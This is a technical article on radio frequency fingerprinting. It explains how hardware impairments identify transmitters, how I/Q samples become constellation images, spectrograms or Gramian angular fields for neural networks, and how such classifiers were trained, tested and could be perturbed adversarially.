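# Adversarial attacks on image-based radio frequency fingerprinting

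## How a radio transmitter is identified from its signal

Radio frequency (RF) fingerprinting, also called specific emitter identification, identifies a radio transmitter by the small distortions its hardware adds to the signal. A receiver ordinarily identifies a transmitter by decoding the packet and reading the address in its header, but anyone who can write a packet can write a false address. Fingerprinting works on the received waveform itself, as *From Identification to Discovery* (2026) explains, and uses the traces left by oscillators, mixers and amplifiers, which no factory can make exactly alike. In the image-based form, software turns a stretch of received signal into a picture, and a neural network of the kind built for photographs predicts which device sent it. Small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make such networks give wrong answers, and researchers have begun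 to test how far this weakness carries over to radio.

### Samples on a plane

A radio wave carries data through changes in the strength and phase of a carrier, which is a steady oscillation at a fixed frequency f₀. (Phase is the position of the wave within its cycle.) Two numbers describe the wave at any instant. The in-phase component, I, measures how much of the wave lines up with a reference cosine, and the quadrature component, Q, how much lines up with a second reference a quarter of a cycle away:

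x(t) = I cos(2πf₀t) + Q sin(2πf₀t)

The pair of numbers is an I/Q sample. On a plot with I on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical, a sample's distance from the origin is the wave's amplitude and its angle is the wave's phase.

Binary phase shift keying (BPSK) is one of the simplest ways to encode bits in such a wave. The transmitter sends I = +1 for a one and I = −1 for a zero, and keeps Q at zero. Every sample of an ideal BPSK signal would therefore fall on one of two points, and the receiver would only have to check which side of the origin each sample was on.

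Signals from real radios miss those ideal points. AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023), in *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, connected a transmitter to a receiver by coaxial cable, sent a BPSK signal and plotted 8,000 of the received samples. The samples formed a cloud around each ideal point, and the way the clouds spread was specific to that pair of radios. Both were software-defined radios, general-purpose radio hardware in which a program does the signal processing that fixed circuits would otherwise do. Most fingerprinting studies use one as the receiver because it gives access to raw samples, which commercial chips seldom expose.

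The signal is processed before it is plotted. AlHazbi and colleagues used a gain control to even out the signal level, a synchroniser to pick the right instants to sample, and a Costas loop, which tracks the phase of the carrier, to keep the plot from rotating. These steps make the bits readable, but they also remove some of the hardware's effects on the signal.

### What imperfect hardware does to the samples

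The distortions that make up a fingerprint are called hardware impairments. They are slight enough for a receiver to compensate for them, so they do not disrupt communication (Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues, 2025, in the survey *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security*).

Carrier frequency offset arises because the oscillators in the transmitter and the receiver never run at exactly the same frequency. If they differ by Δf, the samples rotate about the origin by 2πΔf·t after time t. With a difference of 100 hertz, the samples make a full turn every hundredth of a second, and over a longer recording the two BPSK clouds smear into a ring unless the receiver corrects the offset. *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy* (2026) separates this steady rotation from phase noise, a random jitter in the oscillators that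 stretches each cloud into a short arc.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether frequency offset is a good identifier. Oscillators drift with temperature and age. Zhang and colleagues cite a seven-month study of devices using LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard. In that study, the offset changed quickly as each device warmed up after being switched on, but its average stayed fairly stable. They advise removing the offset before classification, especially for cheap devices. Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) view it more favourably in *Replicating the Signature*. They measured 12 Bluetooth Low Energy devices through two receivers, on three Bluetooth channels, by cable and over the air, and found that frequency offset and DC offset together distinguished the devices in all these settings. The two findings are compatible, since one concerns drift over time and the other a change of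 receiver or link.

I/Q imbalance comes from the mixer, which combines the data with the carrier. *ORACLE* (2018) describes how the mixer's I and Q branches differ in gain and are not exactly 90 degrees apart, as they should be. Unequal gains stretch the plot along one axis and a phase error skews it, so a modulation with four points at the corners of a square produces a parallelogram. BPSK shows much less of this distortion because its Q component is zero. In the transmitter equations that Zhang and colleagues give, the imbalance then changes only the length and tilt of the line between the two points, and gain control and phase tracking can largely undo both changes. The modulation therefore partly determines which impairments a picture of the samples can contain.

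DC offset is a constant added to every sample, typically because some of the oscillator's output leaks through the mixer. It shifts the whole plot without changing its shape, so the two BPSK clouds might centre on −0.98 and +1.02. *ORACLE* focuses on I/Q imbalance and DC offset because neither depends on the surroundings or exists only for a particular pairing of transmitter and receiver.

The power amplifier, the last stage before the antenna, also contributes to the fingerprint. An ideal amplifier would multiply every input by the same factor. *Wireless Fingerprinting via Deep Learning* (2020) notes that real ones start to saturate at high input voltages. The strongest samples then come out too weak and slightly shifted in phase, so the outer parts of the plot bend inwards. The saturation curve differs somewhat from one unit to the next. Because the distortion depends on signal strength,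 a device may change its fingerprint when it raises or lowers its transmission power.

### The channel and the receiver

A classifier never gets to see the transmitter's distortions by themselves. Zhang and colleagues write the received signal as

y(t) = R( h(τ,t) ∗ Fₖ(x(t)) ) + n(t)

Here x(t) is the intended signal and Fₖ is the total effect of device k's hardware on it. The signal then passes through the channel h, the path through the air, where walls and other objects reflect it. Convolution (∗) adds up the delayed and weakened copies that arrive by different routes. R is the effect of the receiver's oscillator and mixer, which have the same kinds of flaws as the transmitter's, and n is noise.

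The channel can easily outweigh the other influences on the signal. AlHazbi and colleagues plotted seven successive windows of 100,000 samples each while a person walked close to a radio link. The clouds of samples lost their shape completely in the middle windows and regained it once the disturbance had passed. A constant channel is harder to notice and arguably worse. Aziz, Huso and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Chronicles of Radio Frequency Fingerprinting* that a neural network trained on raw samples cannot tell a consistent flaw in the transmitter from a consistent effect of the channel, and will use either one if it lowers the training error. A system trained and tested in the same room on the same day may therefore identify transmitters partly by the room's effect on the signal.

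The receiver raises a similar problem. When one receiver collects both the training and the test data, its flaws affect every recording in the same way, but replacing it changes the recorded fingerprint of every device. AlHazbi and colleagues found that even switching the radios off and on again disturbed identification. This happened over a cable, so a changing radio path could not be the cause. Impostors must also account for these effects, because a signal they record with other equipment and from another location reflects a different channel and receiver.

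Noise also limits identification. It is usually measured by the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise, expressed in decibels; at 20 decibels, the signal is a hundred times as powerful as the noise. Wireless systems often operate below that level, according to Zhang and colleagues, and hardware impairments are so faint that noise obscures them long before it obscures the message. Errors in the message are measured by the bit error rate, the share of bits that the receiver decodes wrongly. A BPSK receiver reads samples at 0.9 and 1.1 as the same bit, so hardware can displace samples far enough to identify a device while barely changing the bit error rate. An attacker can use the same tolerance to alter the fingerprint and keep the message readable.

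### What the technique is for

The first commercial use was against telephone fraud. In the 1990s criminals intercepted the identifying numbers of analogue mobile phones and programmed them into other handsets, which is called cloning. A clone transmits the original phone's number from different radio hardware. Gregson (1997), in *Two Firms Take Advantage of RF Fingerprinting Opportunities*, reported that cloning would cost the industry an estimated $1 billion that year, and that about 2,200 of some 30,000 analogue cell sites in the United States had fingerprinting equipment by the end of 1996. The equipment compared each phone's signal with the carrier's database and cut off the call if they did not match. One operator, Bell Atlantic NYNEX Mobile, ran it alongside a separate authentication system in all its major markets.

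The usual argument for fingerprinting today concerns small connected devices, such as sensors and household appliances. Cryptographic authentication requires these devices either to hold secret keys that somebody has to distribute and renew, or to run public-key algorithms that strain a low-cost processor and a small battery. Fingerprinting requires nothing extra of the transmitter because the receiver does all the processing, so it suits devices already in use. However, it offers no security guarantee. *To See or Not to See* (Feng and Sehatbakhsh, 2025) contrasts the provable security of cryptographic methods with the fingerprinting literature, where few studies test against spoofing, the impersonation of a legitimate device.

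*A Survey of Machine Learning-based Physical-Layer Authentication in Wireless Communications* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents the approach as a complement to cryptography. One reason it gives is the replay attack, in which an adversary records a valid transmission and sends it again later without breaking any cipher. The survey somewhat overstates the point, since protocols that demand a fresh response each time are designed to stop replays. But checking the radio hardware does help a device that runs no such protocol, because the replayed bits, though correct, carry the distortions of the attacker's transmitter.

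Identifying a transmitter from its signal is perhaps most clearly useful for satellites. Many satellites in orbit do not use cryptography and have too little processing power to add it, and others lost their protection when keys leaked, according to *Watch This Space* (2023). *Sticky Fingers* (2024) predicts that such legacy systems will stay in service for years or decades. A ground station that recognises the transmitter can still gain some confidence that the data came from the satellite.

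Fingerprinting can also be used for surveillance, because a phone's oscillator and mixer stay the same even when it changes the address in its packets. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment on 17 phones, laptops and other mobile devices in which Bluetooth hardware fingerprints made tracking feasible, though sometimes unreliable. The owner of a tracked device therefore has a reason to defeat the classifier.

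### From measured features to neural networks

Aziz and colleagues, who reviewed 276 papers, trace the research back to a 1993 paper by Lawrence Langley on telling individual radars apart by unintended features of their pulses. For about a decade afterwards, researchers concentrated on transients, the brief irregularities as a transmitter switches on. Transients contain a lot of detail, but they are so short that a receiver needs a high sampling rate to capture them. In 2008 a study of WiFi cards showed that steady-state features such as frequency offset and I/Q imbalance, which are present throughout an ordinary transmission, could also identify devices. In the following years, engineers chose such features by hand, summarised them with statistics such as the mean, standard deviation and skewness, and passed the results to a conventional classifier.

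In 2018, several groups began giving raw I/Q samples directly to convolutional neural networks, which slide small learned filters along their input. *ORACLE* dates from that year. *PAST-AI* (2020) applied the approach to Iridium, a constellation of communication satellites in low orbit, to try to identify which satellite sent a signal. Aziz and colleagues call the fit between these networks and I/Q data something of an accident, since the networks came from other fields and the samples happened to have the kind of structure that their filters exploit. With this method, researchers no longer had to choose features, but Meng and colleagues note that it needs more training data and makes it harder to see what a decision is based on.

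Researchers later began converting signal samples into images, partly because raw samples are noisy. Combining many samples in one image averages out some of the noise, and it lets researchers reuse networks already trained on millions of photographs. Some images show where the samples fall on the I/Q plane. Others, called spectrograms, show how the signal's strength varies with time and frequency.

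### Closed and open sets

Whatever its input, the classifier has to turn what it finds into a name. A closed-set classifier chooses among K enrolled devices and has no other answer available. Its last layer computes a score zₖ for each device, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier selects the device with the highest probability. It also assigns any transmitter that is not enrolled the name of whichever of the K enrolled devices it most resembles, so a closed-set classifier is poorly suited to access control even when nobody attacks it.

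An open-set classifier can label a device as unknown. One simple method rejects a signal when the highest softmax probability falls below a threshold, on the assumption that unfamiliar devices will produce low probabilities. Another adds an output, K + 1, for all unfamiliar devices. A third compares the signal's features with stored examples from each enrolled device and rejects the signal if none are close enough. Zhang and colleagues note that most research has studied the closed-set task, so a wrong identity in an experiment does not necessarily mean that an intruder would get past a system with a rejection step.

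An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually small, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Instead of altering the samples at random, as noise does, an attacker works out which small change moves the classifier's scores the most. In radio, unlike in photographs, the change can also corrupt the data being transmitted. When Albousayri and Hamdaoui allowed larger perturbations against a Bluetooth classifier, impersonation succeeded more often, but the bit error rate also rose.

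## Turning radio samples into images

The method used to convert radio samples into pixels determines which traces of the hardware the network can learn from and affects what an attacker can do. The standard way to find a harmful perturbation is to calculate the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's error would change if each input value changed slightly. An attacker who can only alter a transmission has to calculate the gradient back through the conversion to the waveform, which not every conversion allows.

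### Counting samples on the I/Q plane

A constellation image is a two-dimensional histogram. Software divides the I/Q plane into small squares, called tiles, and each pixel records how many samples fell in one tile.

Each image is made from a chunk of consecutive samples. AlHazbi and colleagues used 100,000 samples per image, as did *Adversarial Machine Learning for Image-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting* (Papangelo, Pistilli and colleagues, 2024) and *HidePrint* (Oligeri and Sciancalepore, 2024). The *HidePrint* radios sent 250,000 symbols per second and the receiver kept about one sample per symbol, so each image took 0.4 seconds of continuous transmission. *PAST-AI*, which dealt with satellites, used 10,000 samples per image. Its receiver used only one type of broadcast message and needed about seven minutes of a satellite's pass to collect that many. Collecting more would often have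 meant waiting for the next pass, at least 92 minutes later. Larger chunks average out more noise but leave fewer images for training. With 10,000 samples per image, *PAST-AI* had 155 images per satellite.

All four studies classify the images with versions of ResNet, a family of neural networks for photographs. Its standard input is 224 by 224 pixels, so the software divides the plane into 224 × 224 = 50,176 tiles. Papangelo and colleagues give the side of a tile as

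l = (I_max − I_min) / 224

and use the same limits for Q. In *PAST-AI* the samples are stretched to fit between −1 and 1, which makes l about 0.0089. A sample with I = 0.504 then lands in a column of tiles that covers every value from 0.500 to 0.509.

The choice of limits strongly affects how much detail the image shows. A BPSK signal forms two compact clouds and leaves most of the plane empty. If the plane is 2.4 units wide and each cloud is 0.2 units wide, a cloud spans only about 19 of the 224 columns. AlHazbi and colleagues therefore split each chunk into its left and right clouds and trim them before counting. Oligeri and Sciancalepore describe a similar procedure in more detail. They discard the outermost samples on each axis, about 2,000 of the 100,000, and mirror the left cloud onto the right one, so the image shows a single cloud that fills the frame. A DC offset can still leave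 a trace. For example, clouds centred on −0.98 and +1.02 end up at 0.98 and 1.02 after mirroring, so they do not quite coincide.

### From counts to colours

The last step converts the counts into pixel values between 0 and 255, and here the published versions differ.

*PAST-AI* uses a grey scale, with black for empty tiles and lighter shades for fuller ones, but gives no exact formula for converting counts to shades. Its illustration combines 679,740 samples from one satellite, and the fullest tiles hold about 5,500. A tile with 400 samples would get a grey value of about 19 if the software scaled counts in proportion to that maximum, but it would be white if the software capped counts at 255. An image of 10,000 samples with the same distribution would have only about 80 in its fullest tile, so the cap would have no effect.

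AlHazbi and colleagues spread the count over three colour layers. For a tile with x samples, their rule is:

- from 0 to 255: red = 0, green = 0, blue = x
- from 256 to 511: red = 0, green = x − 255, blue = 255
- above 511: red = x − 510, green = 255, blue = 255

They clip counts above 767 to 767. Papangelo and colleagues truncate every count at 255 instead. Applied to a few sample counts, the two rules give these values:

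| Samples in the tile | Three-colour rule (red, green, blue) | Truncation at 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0, 0, 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 0, 145, 255 | 255 |
| 511 | 0, 256, 255 | 255 |
| 512 | 2, 255, 255 | 255 |
| 767 or more | 257, 255, 255 | 255 |

The three colour values always add up to the count, so the first rule gives 300 and 400 samples different colours, while truncation gives them the same one. However, the three-colour rule as printed is off by one at its boundaries. A count of 511 gives a green value of 256, which is not a valid pixel value, and at 512 red jumps straight from 0 to 2. Ending the green range at 510 and clipping at 765 would fix both problems. The accompanying text also lists the colours in the opposite order, with red for the lowest counts. These errors hardly matter for a network trained on the images the software actually produced, but anyone who rebuilds the images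 from the description, including an attacker training a stand-in for the victim's classifier, could get slightly different ones.

Papangelo and colleagues, who truncate the counts, also use three colour layers and cite the earlier rule, but they do not explain how the truncated counts fill the layers. If they applied that rule after truncating, the red and green layers would always be empty.

How much truncation matters depends on how tightly the grid fits the clouds. Suppose the two clouds in the earlier example are round and bell-shaped and contain 100,000 samples between them. On the full plane, the fullest tile would hold about 600 samples. After the software trimmed the clouds, overlaid them and fitted the grid to them, the fullest tile would hold about eight. Real clouds are less regular. Oligeri and Sciancalepore, who use the count itself as the pixel value, warn that too many samples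 per image would push many tiles past 255 and lose information. They chose 100,000 samples per image partly by trial and error.

### What the histogram leaves out

Whatever the colour rule, a constellation image does not record the order of the samples in a chunk. As *PAST-AI* notes, the method does not depend on the content of the messages, which helps because the network cannot use a device's address as a shortcut. But the image also loses anything that develops over time, including switch-on transients. Any frequency offset that remains after the receiver's corrections appears only as a smear, which looks much the same whichever way the samples rotate.

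The image also discards each sample's exact position within its tile. A sample can lie up to l/2 from the tile's centre along either axis without changing the image, which gives a forger some margin for error. AlHazbi and colleagues consider this loss unavoidable, but they still identified radios more accurately from images than from raw samples.

The tiles also block the gradient. If an attacker moves one sample slightly, it usually stays in the same tile, and the image does not change at all. If it crosses an edge, one count suddenly drops by one and a neighbouring count rises by one. The derivative of a count with respect to a sample's position is therefore zero almost everywhere, and undefined at the edges. The chain rule shows the consequence:

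∂L/∂s = Σ (∂L/∂p) · (∂p/∂c) · (∂c/∂s)

Here L is the classifier's error, s is the position of a sample, c is the count in a tile and p is that tile's pixel value. The sum runs over all tiles. The attacker can use the first factor to choose which pixels to change. The last factor is zero, so the attacker can't use the calculation to work out how to move the samples.

The hard edges between tiles inconvenience an attacker but offer little protection. An attacker could replace them with a smooth approximation, in which each sample also contributes a little to neighbouring tiles, or could search by trial and error. The attacker could also choose the counts first, as Papangelo and colleagues did when they altered images instead of waveforms. Any set of whole-number counts with the right total corresponds to some arrangement of samples, but getting a real transmitter to produce that arrangement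 is a separate problem.

### Spectrograms

Spectrograms have time along one axis and frequency along the other, so they keep the order of events that a constellation image throws away.

In *Towards Scalable and Channel-Robust Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification for LoRa*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made spectrograms from the preamble, the fixed sequence that opens every packet. A LoRa preamble consists of repeated chirps, tones that sweep steadily upwards through the channel's frequency band. In these experiments, each chirp crosses a 125-kilohertz band in about a millisecond. The preamble is the same for every device, so it contains no address for the neural network to learn. Before making the image, the software finds the start of the packet, removes the carrier frequency offset and scales the signal to a standard power.

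It then applies the short-time Fourier transform. This cuts the signal into short overlapping segments and measures how much of each frequency every segment contains:

S(k, m) = Σₙ s[n] · w[n − mR] · e^(−j2πkn/N)

In this formula, s[n] is the n-th sample, written as the complex number I + jQ, where j is the square root of −1. The window w selects a segment of N samples and moves forward by R samples for each new segment. The exponential is a reference wave that rotates at the k-th frequency, and the sum is large when the segment contains a wave at that frequency. Each segment m produces one column of N values. The spectrogram shows their strength in decibels, 10 log₁₀|S(k, m)|².

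Shen and colleagues set N to 256 and R to 128, so neighbouring segments share half their samples. The receiver took a million samples per second. Eight chirps, which last about 8.2 milliseconds, therefore produce 8,192 samples and an image 256 pixels high and 63 wide. The recording is much shorter than a constellation image requires, so the system can identify a device from a single packet.

The window length sets both the time and frequency resolution of the image. At f_s samples per second, a window of N samples lasts N/f_s seconds and the rows of the image are f_s/N hertz apart. The product of these two values is always one, so improving one resolution worsens the other by the same factor. With N = 256, each window lasts 256 microseconds and the rows are 3.9 kilohertz apart. A window of 1,024 samples would narrow the spacing to just under a kilohertz, but it would span an entire chirp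 and blur the sweep across the whole band. A window of 64 samples would give sharper timing, but the LoRa band would cover only about eight rows.

These choices depend on the signal. Yuan and Sahay (2025), in *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, used WiFi recordings of only 256 samples. They experimented to choose a 50-sample window that gives the most weight to the middle samples. This produced a spectrogram of 50 frequencies by 12 time steps, which they gave to their network as a list of 600 numbers instead of an image.

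The size of a spectrogram can vary even within one radio standard. LoRa devices can change their spreading factor, a setting that trades speed for range, and each step up doubles the length of a chirp. *Towards Length-Versatile and Noise-Robust Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2022) shows that the image for spreading factor 9 is about four times as wide as the one for spreading factor 7. The classifier must either accept images of different widths or have some way to make the widths equal. Constellation images do not have this problem, since a histogram has the same number of tiles however many samples go into it.

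### Phase and the path back to the waveform

The Fourier transform gives a strength and a phase for each time and frequency, and the spectrogram discards the phase. Rotating all the samples by the same angle would therefore leave the image unchanged. Some information about phase survives indirectly, because overlapping segments must be consistent with the same values for the samples they share.

This overlap also means that not every picture is a possible spectrogram. With the settings of Shen and colleagues, every sample in a segment also belongs to one of the two neighbouring segments. If the columns on either side of another are blank, the samples they cover must be zero, so the column between them must be blank too. An attacker who edits pixels freely can easily produce an image that no radio signal could.

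Unlike tile counting, the transform lets the gradient through. Each value S(k, m) is a weighted sum of samples, so a small change to a sample changes the result by a predictable amount. Taking the strength and converting it to decibels are also smooth, except where the strength is exactly zero. An attacker can therefore calculate how each sample of the waveform affects the classifier's error. The steps before the transform complicate this somewhat, particularly the search for the start of the packet, which selects one sample or another and has no useful derivative.

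### Cancelling the channel

Spectrograms still contain the effects of the radio path, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. Shen and colleagues proposed the channel-independent spectrogram to remove most of this distortion while keeping the effects of the hardware. Leaving noise aside, they write each value of the transform as a product:

S(k, m) = H(k, m) · F(X(k, m))

X(k, m) is the ideal signal at frequency k in segment m, F is the effect of the transmitter's hardware on it, and H(k, m) is the effect of the channel. The product form is a good approximation as long as echo delays are much shorter than the window. The longest typical echo spread in the simulations was 300 nanoseconds, far shorter than a 256-microsecond window.

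Dividing each column by the one before it gives

C(k, m) = S(k, m+1) / S(k, m) = [H(k, m+1) / H(k, m)] · [F(X(k, m+1)) / F(X(k, m))]

If the channel barely changes between two neighbouring segments, the first ratio is close to one and drops out. Only the ratio of the hardware terms remains. The final image shows 10 log₁₀|C(k, m)|², and has one column fewer than the ordinary spectrogram, or 62 instead of 63. (The text of the paper describes dividing each column by the next one, whereas its formula does the reverse. The choice only switches the sign of the pixel values.)

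Suppose that at one frequency the transmitted signal has strength 2 in one segment and 3 in the next, and that a wall halves both. The receiver measures 1 and 1.5, so the ratio is still 1.5, or 3.5 decibels, and the wall's effect cancels. If someone walks past and the channel passes 50% of the signal in the first segment but only 45% in the second, the ratio falls to 1.35, or 2.6 decibels, and part of the channel's effect stays in the image.

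The radio channel usually changes little between neighbouring segments, which start only 128 microseconds apart. In that time, a person walking at 2 metres per second moves about a quarter of a millimetre. This is tiny compared with the wavelength of LoRa signals at 868 megahertz, about 35 centimetres, so the echoes hardly shift. Treating the channel as nearly constant is therefore reasonable indoors, but less so for fast vehicles.

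Division can also remove part of the fingerprint, because it cancels anything that affects neighbouring columns equally. For example, if a transmitter's filter always weakens one frequency by the same proportion, that effect disappears along with the channel's. Noise does not cancel, so at frequencies where the signal is very weak, the division mostly compares one noise value with another.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, prefer to keep the ordinary spectrogram. They point out that a logarithm already turns the product of effects into a sum. When noise is low,

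log|S| ≈ log|receiver| + log|channel| + log|transmitter|

and the network can learn to ignore the first two terms. To teach it this, they show it pairs of recordings of the same device, made by different receivers and passed through different simulated channels, and reward it for producing similar features for both. This is called Siamese training. On a public dataset with ten test conditions, some with a person walking around, the ordinary spectrogram combined with this training identified devices more accurately than the channel-independent one did in every condition.

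The channel-independent spectrogram also performed worse overall than the ordinary one when Ma and colleagues gave both the same Siamese training. Only the image differed, so the result supports their suggestion that division removes useful hardware features, although they did not directly measure which ones. Unlike the ordinary spectrogram, the channel-independent version does not need training data that imitates the channels encountered later.

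The gradient passes through the division too, except where the denominator is zero. With half-overlapping segments, each sample affects at most two columns of the ordinary spectrogram and three of the channel-independent one. An attacker could therefore calculate a perturbation for the waveform. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead added theirs directly to the channel-independent spectrogram in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*. This simplified the experiment but was not mathematically necessary.

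### Gramian angular fields

A less common option compares every sample with every other. Wang and Oates (2015), in *Imaging Time-Series to Improve Classification and Imputation*, developed the Gramian angular field for time series in general, such as heart recordings. The method takes a series of ordinary numbers, so I and Q need separate images. It first rescales the series so that its values run from −1 to 1, and then turns each value xᵢ into an angle φᵢ = arccos(xᵢ). The pixel in row i and column j is

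G(i, j) = cos(φᵢ + φⱼ) = xᵢxⱼ − √(1 − xᵢ²) · √(1 − xⱼ²)

For the series 1, 0, −1, the angles are 0, 90 and 180 degrees, and the rows of the image are (1, 0, −1), (0, −1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). Time runs from the top left corner to the bottom right.

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Specific Emitter Identification Based on RepVGG and Gramian Angular Field*, applied the method to ten radar transmitters. They made one image from I, one from Q and one from the amplitude √(I² + Q²), and stacked the three like the colour layers of a photograph. Each image measured 256 by 128 pixels. The formula produces a square image, so they must have resized or cropped it, but they do not describe how.

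The main practical problem is image size, because a series of n samples needs n × n pixels. A chunk of 100,000 samples would need ten billion. Wang and Oates shrink the image by first averaging neighbouring samples, which removes some noise but also removes rapid variations that, in radio, may be part of the fingerprint.

Sources differ on how much information the transformation itself loses. *Temporal signals to images* (2020) calls it irreversible because the final image no longer contains the time coordinate used in an intermediate step. This reason is not entirely convincing, since the row and column numbers still record the order of the samples. The transformation more clearly loses the original scale and the sign. Reversing the sign of every value in the example above gives −1, 0, 1, and the same image. Wang and Oates note that rescaling the series to run from 0 to 1 instead removes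 the sign ambiguity. The diagonal then determines every rescaled value, because xᵢ = √((G(i, i) + 1)/2).

Because the sign is lost, reversing the sign of Q alone changes none of the three images that Zeng and colleagues use, even though it makes the samples rotate in the opposite direction on the I/Q plane. Their classifier therefore cannot tell a positive frequency offset from an otherwise identical negative one. An attacker can still compute the gradient with respect to the samples almost everywhere, because the formula is smooth except at values of exactly −1 and 1. The rescaling always maps the smallest sample to −1 and the largest to 1, so an attacker would have to handle those samples separately.

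## Training the image classifier and testing it without an attacker

Most image-based fingerprinting systems begin with a neural network already trained on photographs. Researchers replace its last layer and retrain the network on images made from each enrolled transmitter's signals, a shortcut called transfer learning.

### Adapting a network built for photographs

*PAST-AI* used ResNet-18, and AlHazbi and colleagues used ResNet-50. ResNet is short for residual network, and the number is how many layers it has. Each block of the network computes a correction f(x) to its input x and outputs x + f(x). When no correction is useful, a block can leave its input almost unchanged, which makes networks with many layers easier to train. Both networks had already been trained to sort ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, into 1,000 categories.

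ResNet-18 reduces an image to 512 numbers, called features, and its last layer combines them into one score per category. *PAST-AI* replaces this layer, which has 1,000 outputs, with one that has 66, one per satellite. The new layer's weights, about 34,000 in total, are trained from scratch, while the network's other weights, about 11 million, start from values learned on photographs.

Developers can freeze these copied weights or retrain them all. *PAST-AI* compromises by raising the learning rate (the size of each update) with depth. The first layers detect edges and curves, which are useful in any picture, so they change little. The later layers respond to more specific patterns and change a lot.

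Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. The usual choice for this task is cross-entropy, which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer*, write as

L = −(y₁ log p₁ + … + y_K log p_K)

Here pₖ is the softmax probability for device k, and yₖ is 1 for the device that sent the signal and 0 for all the others. Only the true device's term remains, so the loss is −log p for that device. It is 0.11 if the network gives the true device a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. The derivative of the loss with respect to score zₖ is pₖ − yₖ. Each training step therefore raises the true device's score and lowers the others, most strongly when the network gave a wrong device a high probability.

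### Sixty-six satellites

*PAST-AI* was an early large-scale demonstration. The team put one antenna out of an apartment window and recorded signals from the 66 Iridium satellites for 589 hours, collecting about 102 million samples. They used 60% of each satellite's 155 images for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20%, or 31 images, for testing, and repeated the experiment with 30 random splits of the images.

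The classifier identified the right satellite for about 82% of the test images, compared with 1.5% for random guessing. The hit rate, meaning the share of a satellite's images that the classifier identified correctly, was above 0.9 for 24 satellites but below 0.5 for four. Accuracy rose above 0.9 when the team removed the nine satellites with the worst test results. Using the test results to choose which satellites to remove inflates the score for the rest, and an operator who did the same would be unable to authenticate the nine removed satellites.

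The team also tried to confirm the identity of one satellite at a time, using an autoencoder trained only on that satellite's data. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds inputs that resemble its training data well and other inputs badly, so a large error suggests a different transmitter. For satellite 25, the error ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 on the satellite's own data and mostly from 0.7 to 1.4 on data from the others. The team measured the separation by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an input from another satellite produces a larger error than a genuine one. The AUC was above 0.93 for every satellite.

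*PAST-AI* summarises these results as an accuracy between 0.8 and 1, depending on the scenario, but the two figures are different measures. The 0.8 is the share of correct identifications among 66 satellites, while the 1 is an AUC, which describes how well the errors separate before anyone has chosen a threshold for accepting a signal.

The random division may also have made the test easier. About half of the satellite passes yielded at least 20,000 samples, enough for two images, so one image from a pass could end up in the training set and another in the test set. Sammartino, Denis and Di Pietro avoided this in *QUASAR* (2026) by assigning each pass entirely to one set. They recorded 37 radar satellites over 28 days and trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each, using spectrograms and a convolutional network combined with a simulated quantum circuit. For 28 satellites, the classifier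 recognised every test image of its target. For the other nine, the proportion recognised ranged from 0.25 to 0.93. This task differs from naming one satellite among 66, but reliability again varied greatly between transmitters of similar design.

### Switching the radios off and on

Researchers had known for some years that accuracy tends to collapse when a classifier trained on signals from one day is tested on signals from another, and they mostly blamed the radio channel. AlHazbi and colleagues tested this explanation with seven radios of the same model, the USRP X310. Six transmitted in turn, and the seventh was always the receiver. They call a set of six recordings, one from each transmitter, a "run".

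In the first experiment, they connected the radios by cable to exclude the effects of the wireless channel. They made 13 runs over three days and switched both radios off and on after every five-minute recording. They then trained ResNet-50 on raw I/Q samples from up to 12 runs and tested it on a run left out of training. Average accuracy was between about 0.3 and 0.6, compared with 0.17 for guessing, and adding more training runs did not improve it.

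They then recorded each transmitter over the cable continuously for three days and divided each recording into ten parts. A network trained on some parts and tested on others had an error rate of only about 1%, even though the parts could be days apart. Accuracy also recovered when the radios did restart, if the input was constellation images. After training on five runs, accuracy exceeded 0.9 with these images, compared with about 0.35 with raw samples.

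The last experiment used a radio link in a house, with the transmitter in the living room, the receiver in the kitchen 10 metres away and two people walking about. The researchers made 12 runs over four days, with restarts in between.

| Link | Restart between training and test | Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | Yes | Raw samples | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Cable | No | Raw samples | About 0.99 |
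| Cable | Yes | Images | Above 0.9 after five runs |
| Air | Yes | Raw samples | About 0.5 |
| Air | Yes | Images | 0.6 to 0.85, rising with more runs |

Results over the air varied considerably between trials. AlHazbi and colleagues give a "variance" of about 0.2 for images and 0.6 for raw samples. These are presumably the widths of the ranges in their graph, because the variance of a score between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25. Some trials with raw samples scored above 0.8, and the researchers warn that such trials can lead to exceptional claims that do not hold when the experiment is repeated. Two larger networks reached 0.89 on images, with variances of 0.013 and 0.010. If those are true variances, individual trials still typically differed from the average by about 0.1.

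The near-perfect result without restarts also needs some caution. Each transmitter was recorded in a single unbroken session, so anything peculiar to that session, including the state of the receiver, identified the transmitter as well as its hardware did.

### What a restart changes

AlHazbi and colleagues suspected the software that sets up the radio at each start, but hardware warm-up is an alternative explanation. *On the Impact of the Hardware Warm-Up Time* (2023) reports that devices took about 12 minutes after activation to stabilise, and that models trained on the stable signal performed poorly on signals from the first minutes of the same session. The five-minute recordings may therefore have captured radios that were still warming up, while the three-day recordings were almost entirely of stable radios.

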